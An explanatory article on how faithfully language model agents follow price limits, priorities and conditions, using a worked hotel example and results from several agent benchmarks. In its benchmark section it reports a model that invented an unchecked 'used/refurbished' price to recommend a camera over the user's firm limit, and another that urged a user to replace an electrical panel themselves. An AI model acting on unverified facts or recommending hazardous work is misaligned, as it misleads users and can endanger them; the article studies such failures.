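# How faithfully language model agents follow limits, priorities and conditions in user instructions

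## Limits, priorities and conditions in one request

A language model agent is a language model that acts over several steps through tools such as search, booking or payment. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, make a similar distinction between a plain language model, which only generates text, and an agent, which turns a person's intent into real-world procedures. For example, Booking.com has an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*.

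Requests to an agent usually include limits, priorities or conditions. A user might set a maximum price, care more about one thing than another, or give a rule that applies only if the flight is late. Operations research (the mathematics of finding the best option under limits) and decision theory (the formal study of choice) provide exact ways to write all of these, so anyone can work out which choice a request calls for and check whether the agent made it.

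Mistakes matter more when a user delegates a task, because the agent acts before the user sees the options. In the "Human Not Present" mode of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, the user approves only a set of constraints, and the agent then assembles and approves the purchase. Many people seem wary of this. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

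### A hotel for a conference

Take someone who is travelling to a conference and gives an agent this request:

> The hotel can cost at most $200 a night. Walking time to the venue matters most, and guest rating only breaks ties. If I land after 22:00, the hotel must have a 24-hour desk.

The agent's search turns up six hotels.

| Hotel | Price per night | Minutes on foot | Guest rating | 24-hour desk |
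|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $190 | 5 | 7.8 | no |
| B | $205 | 3 | 9.4 | yes |
| C | $120 | 12 | 9.0 | yes |
| D | $198 | 5 | 8.6 | no |
| E | $185 | 9 | 8.2 | yes |
| F | $195 | 11 | 9.6 | yes |

If the flight lands at 18:00, the desk rule doesn't apply and the price ceiling is the only limit. It removes B, which costs $5 too much. Of the five hotels left, A and D tie for the shortest walk. Guest rating breaks the tie, and the faithful answer is D because its 8.6 beats A's 7.8.

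Now suppose the flight lands at 23:30. A and D have no night desk and B is still too expensive, which leaves C, E and F. E is nine minutes away, F 11 and C 12, so the faithful answer is E, with no tie for the ratings to break.

The second answer is E, even though it has the lowest rating of the three and C would save $65 a night for three more minutes of walking. The user set a maximum price but didn't ask to save money below it. An agent can point out C and ask, but if it books C without asking, it is following a guess about what the user would have liked instead of the request.

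### Hard constraints, soft preferences and trade-offs

A hard constraint is a requirement that a result must meet to be acceptable. The price ceiling is one, and so is the night desk when the landing is after 22:00. The options that meet every hard constraint make up the feasible set, which here is A, C, D, E and F for the early landing and C, E and F for the late one. A soft preference is a wish that improves a result when met but isn't required. Walking time and guest rating are soft preferences, so C's 12-minute walk makes it worse than E but still acceptable.

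*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 281 travel-planning tasks, uses the same division. Hard constraints determine which options are feasible, and a utility function ranks those options by giving each a number for how much the user would like it. To find the right answers, the researchers turn each constraint into a database filter, list every combination of bookings that passes, and compute the utility of each. This is the same procedure that gave D and E, applied to more than 100,000 hotel offers.

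In 127 of those tasks, though, the utility is a count of features from a wish list, so a hotel that lacks one feature can make up for it with another. Choice researchers call a rule like this compensatory, and they call a rule non-compensatory if strength on one criterion can't make up for weakness on another. Brathwaite, Vij and Walker (2017) point out in *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* that almost all the models researchers use to describe people's choices are compensatory, even though psychologists have plenty of evidence that people often choose in other ways.

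One non-compensatory rule on their list is the conjunctive rule, under which a person considers only the options that meet all of a set of requirements. Their example is a renter with a maximum rent and a maximum distance from work. Several options often meet all the requirements, so the renter needs another rule to choose between them. The list also includes satisficing, which means taking an option that meets every threshold without looking for the best, and lexicographic order, in which a lower criterion counts only when all higher ones are tied. Dictionaries sort words this way, since the second letter matters only if the first is the same. The hotel request combines a conjunctive rule for the limits with a lexicographic order for walking time and rating, so a good rating can't make up for a longer walk or a price above the limit.

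The words "hard" and "soft" cause some confusion in this literature. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, calls a constraint hard if code can check it, such as a length limit, and soft if checking it requires a judgement of meaning, such as style. By that usage, "the hotel must feel welcoming" is soft even if the user would refuse anything else. Some requests also need more than two categories. The prompt for the shopping agent in *RealWorldShop* (2026) tells it to track hard constraints, soft preferences and "negotiable constraints", and "around $200, but I could stretch" would presumably go in the last group.

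### Faithfulness over many menus

An agent is faithful to a request if, in one set of options after another, it chooses the option that ranks first under the request's own ordering. One right choice is not enough because it can be luck. An agent that picks at random from the six hotels has a one-in-six chance of choosing D.

A wrong rule can do much better than chance. Suppose an agent always books the most expensive hotel that meets the hard constraints. It books D, at $198, for the early landing, which is correct, and F, at $195, for the late landing, which is wrong. If we make every possible smaller menu by removing hotels, and try each one with both landing times, at least one hotel is feasible in 118 cases. The most-expensive rule gives the faithful answer in 90 of them. So a tester needs menus on which a faithful agent and an unfaithful one would book different hotels, and using many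 menus doesn't guarantee that.

Kops and Tsakas model this problem generally by treating an agent as a choice function, which picks one option from every menu. They assume that the agent may overlook some options or consider ones that aren't on offer, and that it then picks the best of those it thinks are available. They show that all of an agent's recommendations can agree with a person's preferences even though the agent ranks the options differently. In one example with three options, the recommendations reveal only that the agent ranks x above y, so z could be anywhere in the ranking. Their model also separates misreading the menu from ranking the options wrongly, since both mistakes can lead to the same choice. An agent that never loads D's page will book A for the early landing, even if it puts walking time and rating in the right order.

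*Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), an economics paper, uses a stricter definition. Delegation is faithful when the agent correctly represents the person's welfare and productivity and gives no weight to any independent objective, such as a platform's. The agent's choices then match those the person would have made directly. This definition depends on what happens inside the agent, which a user can't see from a list of bookings. A definition based on choices captures less, but a tester can check it. The paper also notes that an agent with no platform objective can still depart from what the person would have chosen because it has misrepresented their preferences.

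One particular way to be unfaithful is collapse into one objective, which means choosing as if the request's limits, priorities and conditions were a single score to be maximised. For the hotels, the score might be a weighted sum:

score = −(a × price) − (b × minutes) + (c × rating) + (d × night desk)

where a, b, c and d are positive weights and the night desk counts as 1 or 0. The ceiling has disappeared from this formula. A price of $205 is now just slightly worse than $200, and a short enough walk can pay for the difference.

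An agent can use a single score and still respect the user's limits and priorities if the weights are far enough apart. Suppose a score subtracts a million points for any broken hard constraint and a hundred for each minute of walking, and adds one for each point of guest rating. The highest score goes to D for the early landing and E for the late one. With these weights, no available option can make up for violating a limit or a priority by doing better on something less important. Collapse happens when the weights are close enough to allow this, so the agent makes a trade-off the user had ruled out.

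### How benchmarks keep score

Most benchmarks for following instructions report two rates. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 707 instructions for agents with an average of 11.9 constraints each, defines the constraint success rate as the share of all constraints in the benchmark that the model meets. The instruction success rate is the share of instructions for which it meets every constraint. A conditional constraint counts only when its condition holds, so the hotel request has one constraint for an early landing and two for a late one. If an agent books hotel A for the late landing, it meets the price ceiling but not the requirement for a night desk, so it scores one out of two on constraints and zero on the instruction.

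*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) and *MDP-GRPO* (2026) each use their own names for the same pair. The "instruction-level accuracy" in the table below is easy to mistake for the instruction success rate.

| Work | Single constraints met | Requests with all constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | constraint success rate | instruction success rate |
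| Xu and colleagues | constraint-level pass rate | task-level pass rate |
| Harada and colleagues | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| *MDP-GRPO* | Soft Success Rate | Hard Success Rate |

The two papers also calculate the share of constraints met slightly differently. *MDP-GRPO* calculates it for each request and then averages over requests, while Qi and colleagues pool all the constraints, which gives more weight to requests with more constraints. If a model meets the only constraint in one request and three of nine in another, the averaged rate is 67% and the pooled rate is 40%.

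The share of constraints an agent meets can be much higher than the share of requests in which it meets every constraint. Suppose a request has ten constraints and the agent meets each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, so that missing one constraint doesn't change the chance of missing another, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To meet all ten 95% of the time, it would need to meet each one about 99.5% of the time. If errors aren't independent, the chance of meeting all ten could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Requests average half a miss each, so if no request has more than one miss, half of them fail. If every failed request misses all ten constraints, only 5% fail.

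Harada and colleagues tested the assumption of independence on writing tasks with up to ten instructions, all of which a program could check. For six models from 2024, they multiplied the success rates of the single instructions and compared the result with how often the models followed all of them. The prediction was off by only 2 percentage points on average when they measured the single rates with all ten instructions present, but by 34 points when they measured each instruction on its own. The assumption was therefore fairly accurate, but an instruction's success rate can change a lot when other instructions are added. In their coding tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others.

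Xu and colleagues found the same gap between single-item and whole-task pass rates in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On instructions about things like persona and scope, the 14 models met 90.6% of single items on average. With 6.8 items per task, they would pass about 51% of tasks if misses were independent. The actual rates ranged from 53.0% for the weakest model to 76.5% for the strongest. On format rules, which are much harder for these models, the average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three. The rate for individual constraints never exceeded 40.1%, so independence would predict a pass rate of at most 6.4% with three. Multiplying the single-item rates therefore gives a roughly right but too pessimistic estimate here, probably because misses cluster in harder tasks and weaker models.

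Neither rate measures whether the agent followed the user's priorities, which is a serious gap for a request like the hotel one. An agent that books C for the early landing meets the only hard constraint in force and so scores 100% on both rates, even though C is more than twice as far from the venue as D. A tester could fix this by adding "no feasible hotel is nearer" as a constraint. Qin and colleagues instead check separately whether the agent's choice is feasible and whether it is among the best feasible options, for example in the top 5% or 10%. The models they tested gave feasible answers in 70–90% of tasks but near-best ones in only 20–60%, although the simulated users had explicitly asked for things like the cheapest option.

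## Thresholds: limits, floors and good enough

A threshold is a number that separates acceptable values from unacceptable ones. "At most $200 a night" is a ceiling, and "a guest rating of at least 8" would be a floor. Written as a function of price, the ceiling is a step:

acceptable(price) = 1 if price ≤ 200, and 0 otherwise

Hotel C at $120 and hotel D at $198 both get a 1, so price gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Hotel B at $205 gets a 0, and so would a hotel at $900. If price were treated as a cost instead of a limit, every dollar would count.

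### Satisficing and aspiration levels

The idea of choosing by thresholds alone goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Traditional economic theory, as Simon describes it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), assumed a person who knows a great deal about their surroundings, has stable preferences and can calculate which available action is best. He proposed a less demanding model, in which a person has an aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results, and takes the first option that reaches it. In one of his examples, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as very satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. In 1956 he named this way of choosing "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice".

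Offers for a house usually come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or reject $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will ever offer $25,000. The seller would still prefer $25,000, even though both are very satisfactory, but waiting is costly. The aspiration level can also change during the search, rising if good offers are easy to find and falling if they aren't.

Satisficing therefore combines thresholds with a rule for when to stop looking. Users often set thresholds without wanting the agent to stop early. The conference traveller set a maximum price but also wanted the shortest walk, which the agent can't identify until it has compared all the hotels under $200. If the traveller had said "any hotel up to $200 within 15 minutes' walk is fine", A, C, D, E and F would all be faithful answers for the early landing, and the agent could book the first one it found.

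### Optimising one criterion and limiting the rest

Operations research has a standard form for requests like the traveller's, the epsilon-constraint method. It optimises one criterion and turns each of the others into a limit:

minimise f₁(x), subject to f₂(x) ≤ ε₂, …, fₖ(x) ≤ εₖ

Here x is an option, each f measures it on one criterion, and each ε (epsilon) is the limit for that criterion. In the hotel example, f₁ is minutes on foot, f₂ is the price and ε₂ is 200. Qin and colleagues define the travel tasks in COMPASS the same way, with one objective and a list of equations and inequalities that a booking must satisfy.

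Analysts often solve the problem many times with different values of ε, which shows what a limit costs. This is what happens to the early-landing request as the price ceiling rises, with guest rating still breaking ties:

| Price ceiling | Faithful hotel | Minutes on foot |
|---|---|---|
| $120 to $184 | C | 12 |
| $185 to $189 | E | 9 |
| $190 to $197 | A | 5 |
| $198 to $204 | D | 5 |
| $205 or more | B | 3 |

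As the ceiling rises above $120, the answer changes at only four prices. Ceilings of $198 and $204 both lead to D, so a tester with only this menu couldn't tell whether an agent had applied the $200 limit or raised it to $204 without saying so. The table also shows that going $5 over the limit would shorten the traveller's walk from five minutes to three.

### Penalties for missing a target

Goal programming, which Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson introduced in 1955, takes a different approach. Each criterion gets a target, and the method measures how far an option lands above or below it. For price, this means

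price + under − over = 200

where "under" and "over" are zero or positive and at least one of them is zero. Hotel B has an "over" of 5, and hotel C has an "under" of 80. The method then looks for the option with the smallest total penalty:

minimise (u × under) + (v × over) + penalties for the other goals

The weights u and v determine the kind of target. If only v is positive, the target acts as a soft ceiling, because only overspending is penalised. If only u is positive, it acts as a soft floor. If both are positive, the method penalises prices both above and below $200. Some versions add up all the penalties, as here, while others rank the goals and address the most important first.

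A soft ceiling suits a user who says "try to stay under $200" but not one who says "at most $200", because a hotel over $200 can make up for the penalty by being good in other ways. A soft ceiling gives the same choices as a hard limit only if v is extremely large, like the million-point penalty in the earlier score.

### "At most", "around" and "as cheap as possible"

Small changes in wording can therefore call for different bookings. "Around $200" needs some tolerance on both sides, and there is limited evidence about how much. For *ComboShoppingBench*, a benchmark of shopping for several products at once, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people for the lowest and highest payments they would still call "about" a given amount. The median answers were 17% below the amount and 13% above it, which for $200 gives a range of $166 to $226.

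Suppose the traveller lands early and changes only the words about price:

| Wording | What it means for price | Faithful hotel |
|---|---|---|
| "at most $200" | a hard ceiling | D |
| "around $200" | a range of about $166 to $226 | B |
| "as cheap as possible" | the first thing to optimise | C |

With "around $200", C is too cheap and B is close enough, so B's three-minute walk makes it the best choice. With "as cheap as possible", C is the answer because price now comes before walking time. ("Under $200" differs from "at most $200" only for a hotel that costs exactly $200, and this menu has none.)

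### Three ways to get the ceiling wrong

An agent can misread a ceiling as one of the other two wordings. If it reads "at most $200" as an instruction to minimise price, it books C. The traveller saves $78 compared with D but walks seven minutes longer, a trade they didn't ask for. The usual success rates don't detect this mistake, because C is within the limit.

If it instead treats the ceiling as a cost that other merits can outweigh, it may book B. Suppose the agent values one rating point as much as seven minutes of walking, and each dollar over $200 as much as one minute:

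score = (7 × rating) − minutes − dollars over $200

Hotel B has the highest score, 65.8 − 3 − 5 = 57.8, even though it's the only one that breaks the limit. F scores 67.2 − 11 = 56.2, D scores 60.2 − 5 = 55.2, and the other three score lower.

A larger penalty would rule out B but still wouldn't give the right answer. Once the penalty for each dollar over the limit exceeds the equivalent of 1.32 minutes of walking, F scores best, because its higher rating outweighs the six extra minutes of walking compared with D. The score also wrongly trades walking time against ratings, which the traveller wanted only as a tie-breaker. If the agent used ratings only to break ties but still treated the limit as negotiable, it would book B only if it valued a dollar at less than 0.4 minutes of walking, since B is $5 over the limit and two minutes closer than D.

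The third mistake is to stop at the first acceptable hotel. In the original table's order, that's A, which costs $190 and is as close as D but has a lower rating. The result depends on how the booking site sorts its hotels. If it sorts by price, the first acceptable hotel is C, and the agent appears to be minimising price. If it sorts by rating, the agent books F. If it sorts by walking time, the agent rejects B and takes A or D, so the only harm in stopping early is that it may miss the tie-break.

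With the early landing and the original order, the three mistakes lead to C, B and A respectively, and a faithful agent books D. The late landing is less useful for diagnosis because minimising price and stopping early both lead to C. Stopping early leads there because A has no night desk and B is too expensive.

### Acceptable answers that aren't the best

COMPASS gives the most detailed evidence on whether agents go beyond an acceptable answer to find the best one. In its 281 tasks, the agent plans trips to 20 US national parks. It needs to find only a hotel in 142 tasks, a hotel and a flight in 69, and a hotel, a flight and a permit, for example for a guided tour, in 70. Qin and colleagues had GPT-5 play the user, who talks with the agent over several turns and may mention some limits only later. The agent has 18 tools, such as hotel and flight search.

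In one task, the user wants the cheapest six nights near Death Valley in August, for at most $1,400. During the conversation, the user adds that the hotel must be within 40 km of the park and have air conditioning. Fifty-one packages meet all the limits, and the cheapest costs $1,062.60. The agent gets credit for feasibility if it recommends any of the 51, but only about five are in the top 10%. A harder task, with a flight and hotel for Yosemite, has 1,800 feasible packages.

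This helps to explain why the models' answers were feasible in 70–90% of tasks but near-best in only 20–60%. Tool-call errors explain little of the gap for the stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors in at most about 0.5% of their tool calls, and GPT-5 in 1.45%. Only small open models, such as Qwen3-8B with 12%, did much worse.

The researchers say the main cause is that agents search too little. Stronger models made more distinct working tool calls and found more distinct offers. The researchers also played the user in one conversation with each of two models, asking for the cheapest five-day trip to Yellowstone at any time in August. GPT-5 checked which dates were weekdays, guessed that fares would be lower then, and sampled flights from the beginning, middle and end of the month. Claude Sonnet 4 searched two dates, 5 and 12 August, and gave no reason for choosing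 them. It also booked hotel dates that didn't match the flights.

An agent could produce a gap of this size without misunderstanding the request, just by looking at too few packages. Suppose it looks at n random feasible packages and always recommends the best of them. The chance that its choice is in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 34% for eight packages and doesn't reach 90% until 45. Claude Sonnet 4's recommendations were in the top 5% in 34% of tasks, averaged over five runs of the benchmark. Real searches aren't random, so this doesn't mean the model looked at eight packages.

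The same figure is evidence against pure satisficing. An agent that recommended feasible packages at random would pick one in the top 5% about one time in 20, or somewhat more often when packages tie on a wish list. Claude Sonnet 4 did so several times as often, so it was probably looking for a good option among the few it had seen. A search tool that sorted its results helpfully could also raise the rate, though the agent would still have to search for the right dates and places.

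Another cause is weak use of what the agent has found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 distinct tool calls, and when it did, it found a top-5% option less often. Hard tasks probably need more calls, which could account for part of this. But a version of the same model that could write and run code often made more than 30 calls and kept its success rate up, so the difficulty of the tasks can't be the whole explanation. Across all tasks, code raised the share of recommendations in the top 10% from 57% to 66%. A program can go through every date and sort the results, and it doesn't lose track of an offer it saw 20 calls earlier. (Code has wider uses as a remedy, which need a separate discussion.)

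Agents didn't do much better when simulated users questioned their recommendations than when users readily accepted them. GPT-5 reached the top 5% in 52.4% of tasks with suspicious users and 55.6% with trusting ones, and none of the seven models showed a significant difference. This is consistent with the agents searching too little, since rechecking the few options they have found won't reveal ones they never looked up.

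COMPASS is much less informative about the other two mistakes. Most of its single-objective tasks ask for the lowest price, so an agent that treats every price ceiling as an instruction to minimise price would be right in those tasks. The feasibility rate also doesn't show whether an infeasible itinerary broke the budget, had the wrong dates or lacked an amenity. The models it tested are no longer the strongest available, so current agents may well search more thoroughly.

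### Budget errors and other errors

Li and colleagues report budget errors separately. Each of their 291 tasks asks for a basket of products that go together, such as a phone with accessories that fit it or a meal for a group. The agent also gets five or six coupons, some of which it can't combine. The budget applies to the final payment, after discounts and including delivery.

To make sure every task has a solution, the researchers first find a basket that works and calculate its lowest price. They then set a budget with a margin of about 15% and write the request. The agent may propose a different basket. It succeeds if the products suit the request, the coupons are legal and save as much as possible, the payment fits the budget, the answer explains the plan clearly, and the reported prices are correct.

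The study tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning before answering. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning did best, succeeding in 61.2% of tasks. It met the budget in 86.3% of tasks, so in at least 25.1% of tasks, or almost two-thirds of its failures, it met the budget but failed on something else. For example, only 83.8% of its baskets met every requirement about the products themselves.

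The difference was even larger for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, which met the budget in 82.5% of tasks but succeeded overall in only 11.3%, mainly because few of its answers passed the presentation checks. An overall success rate on a shopping benchmark is therefore a poor measure of whether agents keep to a price limit.

An agent that goes over budget may have miscalculated the discounts rather than chosen to overspend. Qwen3.6-27B met the budget in 74.6% of tasks without extended reasoning but in 63.2% with it. With extended reasoning, it used the calculator 1.19 times per task instead of 4.21 and made more calculation errors. It is also hard to tell a miscalculation from a choice when an agent exceeds a limit on the resources it uses as it works.

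The benchmark also works as an experiment on wording. A fixed formula, unrelated to the task's content, determines whether the request states the budget as a cap, as "around N" or as an explicit range. The researchers accept payments within the same kind of interval for "around N" and for the explicit range, so the only systematic difference between these two is whether the user states the ends of the interval.

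Across all 22 configurations, agents stayed within explicit ranges 87% of the time and within caps 85% of the time, but fell within the interval for "around N" only 49% of the time. They spent too little in 36% of the "around N" tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat "around N" as an upper limit.

Another possible explanation is that agents tend to choose cheap baskets whatever the instruction. The result for caps can't rule this out, because a cheaper basket always satisfies a cap. The result for explicit ranges makes it less likely, since agents usually spent enough when the user gave them a minimum. So these agents can follow a floor, but they often don't infer one from the word "around". This error is also the opposite of the negotiable ceiling in the hotel example, because the agents treated a flexible target as a stricter limit than the user had stated.

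### A camera and a $91 purchase

Two individual cases show what mistakes with ceilings can look like. Neither indicates how common they are.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 490 conversations in which users add or change requirements along the way. In one conversation, the user wanted a camera, and the options were a Canon at $679, a Fujifilm at $899 and a Sony at $1,150. One model, which the paper labels OAI-5.5, first recommended the Fujifilm. When the user then gave a firm limit of $750, the model switched to the Canon, the only camera within the limit.

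Another model, GDM-3.1-Pro, favoured the Canon at first. After the user mentioned a friend who loved the Fujifilm's colours, it recommended the Fujifilm, "used/refurbished". Chen and colleagues don't describe this as better colours outweighing the limit, but as the model changing one of the facts instead of respecting the constraints. The user had given a price of $899, and the model assumed that a cheaper copy existed. Its mistake was relying on a price it hadn't checked. If it had found a real used Fujifilm for $700, it could reasonably have suggested it as an alternative.

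The camera task is one of 100 conversations in which the model has to satisfy several constraints from different turns. The nine models in the main test passed between 49% and 79% of them. In an earlier test, the researchers took 64 cases from this group that models had consistently failed and put all the information into a single prompt. The models then consistently passed 78% of them. So in most of these cases, the models could apply the limits when they saw everything at once, and the difficulty came from the conversation. The researchers describe TurnFlow as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such problems come up in everyday use.

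The second case is a purchase in Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Commerce World*, a simulated market where agents buy and sell. The buyer's instructions were to spend at most $140, get a warranty of at least 12 months and, among the products that meet both limits, put quality first. The search turned up two such products:

| Product | Price | Quality score | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
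| Item A | $91 | 82 | 24 months |
| Item B | $108 | 96 | 24 months |

Item B is the faithful choice because both items are under the ceiling and B has the higher quality. Claude Sonnet 5 bought item A. This one purchase can't show which rule the model used, if it used a consistent rule at all, because several rules lead to item A. An agent that read the ceiling as an instruction to save money would buy it. So would an agent that maximized quality per dollar, since A has slightly more (0.90 points against 0.89), or one that used a weighted sum in which 14 points of quality are worth less than $17.

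The run still scored 0.714 out of 1. Fan and colleagues gave 0.214 for meeting the limits, 0.286 for dropping some optional delivery filters in the right order, and 0.214 for recording both products. The model lost only the 0.286 for choosing by quality. This seems generous from the user's point of view, since the model didn't meet the main preference among the acceptable products. The evaluators gave another run zero because the agent bought a cheaper product with good reviews instead of one that met a required safety check.

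Missing or wrong evidence was a more common problem in this benchmark than bad choices. Of the 2,000 runs in its main set of tasks, 861 fell short of full credit. The main cause was missing or wrong evidence in 314 of these, errors in carrying out the task in 208, and bad choices, including broken constraints, in 159.

### Would the traveller welcome the $205 hotel?

All of this assumes that users mean their ceilings literally, and one could object that they rarely do. The traveller probably chose $200 as a round number before seeing any hotels. B is only $5 over that, and it's two minutes closer than D and has a much better rating. Simon's aspiration levels also move as people learn what is available. Many travellers who saw the whole list might pick B, and an agent that never mentions it isn't being very helpful.

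There is little evidence on how often people's limits are flexible. Li and colleagues' survey of 35 people suggests that $205 easily counts as "about $200", but it didn't cover what they meant by "at most". The simulated shoppers in *RealWorldShop* can have a negotiable budget, but the researchers generated the shoppers' profiles, so they don't show how common this is among real people.

Users can also have good reasons to mean a limit strictly. The traveller's employer might reimburse rooms only up to $200, or the traveller might have only $200 to spend. An agent usually can't see the reason for the limit, and a wrong guess can do much more harm than a right guess does good. Suppose B's shorter walk and better rating are worth $15 a night to the traveller. If the limit was a rough guess, booking B leaves the traveller $8 better off, because B costs $7 more than D. If the employer refuses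 to pay for any room over $200, the traveller has to pay the full $205 for an extra $15 of value, and ends up $190 worse off. Booking B without asking would make sense only if the agent were at least 96% sure that the limit was flexible. These numbers are invented, but the gain from a slightly better hotel will often be small compared with the cost of breaking a real limit.

Limits would also become less useful if agents routinely exceeded them. Users who expected an agent to go 5% over would start saying $190 when they meant $200. An agent that took $190 literally would then miss D, and a user with a truly strict limit would have no simple way to say so.

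Agents should not treat every statement as a strict limit. Chen and colleagues describe a model that they had told to keep track of what the user wanted. It treated the user's general preference for do-it-yourself work as a rule and recommended that the user replace a 200-amp electrical panel themselves instead of hiring an electrician. But "at most $200" is much more explicit than a general preference, and a user who wants some flexibility can say "around $200" or "ideally under $200".

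The agent can also tell the traveller that D is the best hotel within the limit, and that B costs $205, is two minutes closer and has a rating of 9.4. If D is likely to sell out and the booking can be cancelled for free, the agent can reserve D first and mention B afterwards. Either way, the traveller decides whether to spend the extra $5. This takes some of the traveller's time, so an agent shouldn't report every hotel that narrowly misses a limit, but B is clearly worth mentioning because a very small change would make it the best choice. If nobody is available to answer, as in the "Human Not Present" purchases that AP2 allows, the agent should book D.

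If the traveller says yes, the limit becomes $205 and B becomes the faithful choice. The agent then has to act on the new limit, which current agents may do less well than asking the question. Judges in *RealWorldShop* scored shopping conversations from 0 to 2 on several skills. The seven general-purpose models averaged 1.37 for asking clarifying questions and 0.67 for updating the constraints when the user changed them.

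## Strict priority between criteria

Among the hotels that meet the traveller's limits, the agent chooses by lexicographic order, with walking time first and guest rating used only to break ties. To compare two hotels, it finds the most important criterion on which they differ and ignores the less important ones. Hotel D beats hotel F, regardless of F's 9.6 rating, because D is a five-minute walk away and F is 11 minutes away.

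In *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, Wilson and George (2024) write such an order as a list of variables, from most to least important, with a ranking of each variable's values. In their example, a passenger prefers KLM to LAN and, if the airline is the same, a day flight to a night flight. The passenger therefore ranks a daytime KLM flight in economy first, a night-time KLM flight in business second, and a daytime LAN flight in economy last. Travel class isn't on this passenger's list, so two flights that differ only in class tie. The hotel request can also leave ties. If two hotels had the same walking time and rating, either would be a faithful choice.

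### One criterion at a time

An agent can find the best option in steps. It finds the best value of the top criterion, keeps only the options that reach it, and moves on to the next criterion:

m* = the shortest walk among the feasible hotels

then maximise rating(x), subject to minutes(x) = m*

This again gives D for the early landing, where m* is five minutes, and E for the late one, where m* is nine minutes. The rating step has the same form as the epsilon-constraint method, except that the limit on walking time comes from the menu instead of the user.

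The order of the steps matters. An agent that started with guest rating would book F for both landings, because F has the highest rating of the feasible hotels.

A mistake on the top criterion also affects the final choice. If the agent's search misses A and D, it will treat nine minutes as the shortest walk and book E for the early landing. It will have applied the right priority to an incomplete list. Missing F would do no harm, since F's walk rules it out. So an agent with little time to search should focus on finding options that do well on the top criterion, for example by sorting hotels by distance from the venue.

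### Imitating a priority with weights

Many systems choose by a single score instead. The score from the discussion of ceilings valued one rating point as much as seven minutes of walking. Suppose the agent keeps the $200 ceiling as a hard limit and uses that score only to rank the feasible hotels:

score = (7 × rating) − minutes

| Hotel | 7 × rating | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 67.2 | 11 | 56.2 |
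| D | 60.2 | 5 | 55.2 |
| C | 63.0 | 12 | 51.0 |
| A | 54.6 | 5 | 49.6 |
| E | 57.4 | 9 | 48.4 |

The agent books F, so it keeps to the user's limit but still makes a trade the user ruled out.

Other weights would give the right answer. For the early landing, D scores higher as long as a rating point is worth less than six minutes. For the late landing, a rating point has to be worth less than about 1.4 minutes, because E is only two minutes closer than F and is rated 1.4 points lower. An agent that valued a rating point at three minutes would correctly book D for the early landing and wrongly book F for the late one.

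There is a simple way to choose weights that are safe for the whole table. The ratings of the feasible hotels range from 7.8 to 9.6, a difference of 1.8 points, and their walking times differ by at least a minute unless they tie. If one minute outweighs 1.8 rating points, no rating can make up for even the smallest difference in walking time. The score then puts the feasible hotels in exactly the traveller's order. In general, the weight on the top criterion must satisfy

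weight > (range of the lower criterion) ÷ (smallest gap on the top criterion)

when the lower criterion has a weight of one. The smaller the gaps, the more extreme the weight has to be. If the site listed walking times to the second, one second would have to outweigh 1.8 points, so a minute would have to outweigh 108. More criteria have a similar effect. Suppose the traveller wanted price to break any ties that remained after ratings. The feasible prices span $78 and ratings come in steps of 0.1, so a rating point must be worth more than $780, and a minute more than $1,482 (1.8 × 780 + 78).

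Weights that work for one menu can therefore fail on the next. Suppose the agent values a minute at two rating points, which is enough for this table, and the site then adds a hotel 4.5 minutes away with a rating of 7.4. The new hotel is closer than D, so it ranks first under the traveller's priorities. But the half minute it saves is worth only one rating point, and D's rating is 1.2 points higher, so the agent books D. Comparing one criterion at a time avoids this problem because it doesn't use weights.

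### Why no score works for every possible hotel

If walking time can take any value in a range, no score, however complicated its formula, can represent the traveller's ranking.

Suppose there were such a score, u(t, r), for a hotel with walking time t and rating r, and that the traveller always preferred the hotel with the higher score. If two hotels have the same walking time t, the traveller prefers one rated 9 to one rated 8, so u(t, 9) is greater than u(t, 8). There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so we can choose one between these two scores and call it q(t).

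If s is a shorter walking time than t, the traveller prefers even the hotel rated 8 at walking time s to the one rated 9 at walking time t, so u(s, 8) is greater than u(t, 9). Then q(s) is greater than q(t), so every walking time has a different fraction. But a numbered list can contain all the fractions, and no numbered list can contain every real number in a range. There are therefore too few fractions for all the walking times, and the score can't exist.

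Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) note in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* that textbooks often use this order as an example of a discontinuous preference, one that can flip after a tiny change. If two hotels are exactly the same distance away, one rated 10 ranks above one rated 7, but it would rank below if it were a centimetre further away.

Real lists of hotels are finite and booking sites round their numbers, so some score always ranks a given list correctly. The problem in the proof arises when one fixed score has to work on every list, because some list will contain a gap too small for that score to handle.

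### Do people mean it literally?

One could object that almost nobody wants a strict order. Suppose a $190 hotel six minutes from the venue had a rating of 9.8. For the early landing, the strict order would still select D, which is one minute closer but has a rating of 8.6. Many travellers would rather walk the extra minute. Goswami and colleagues say cases like this are the main reason the order can seem unreasonable. They add that researchers often consider it more useful as a rule of thumb than as an exact decision rule.

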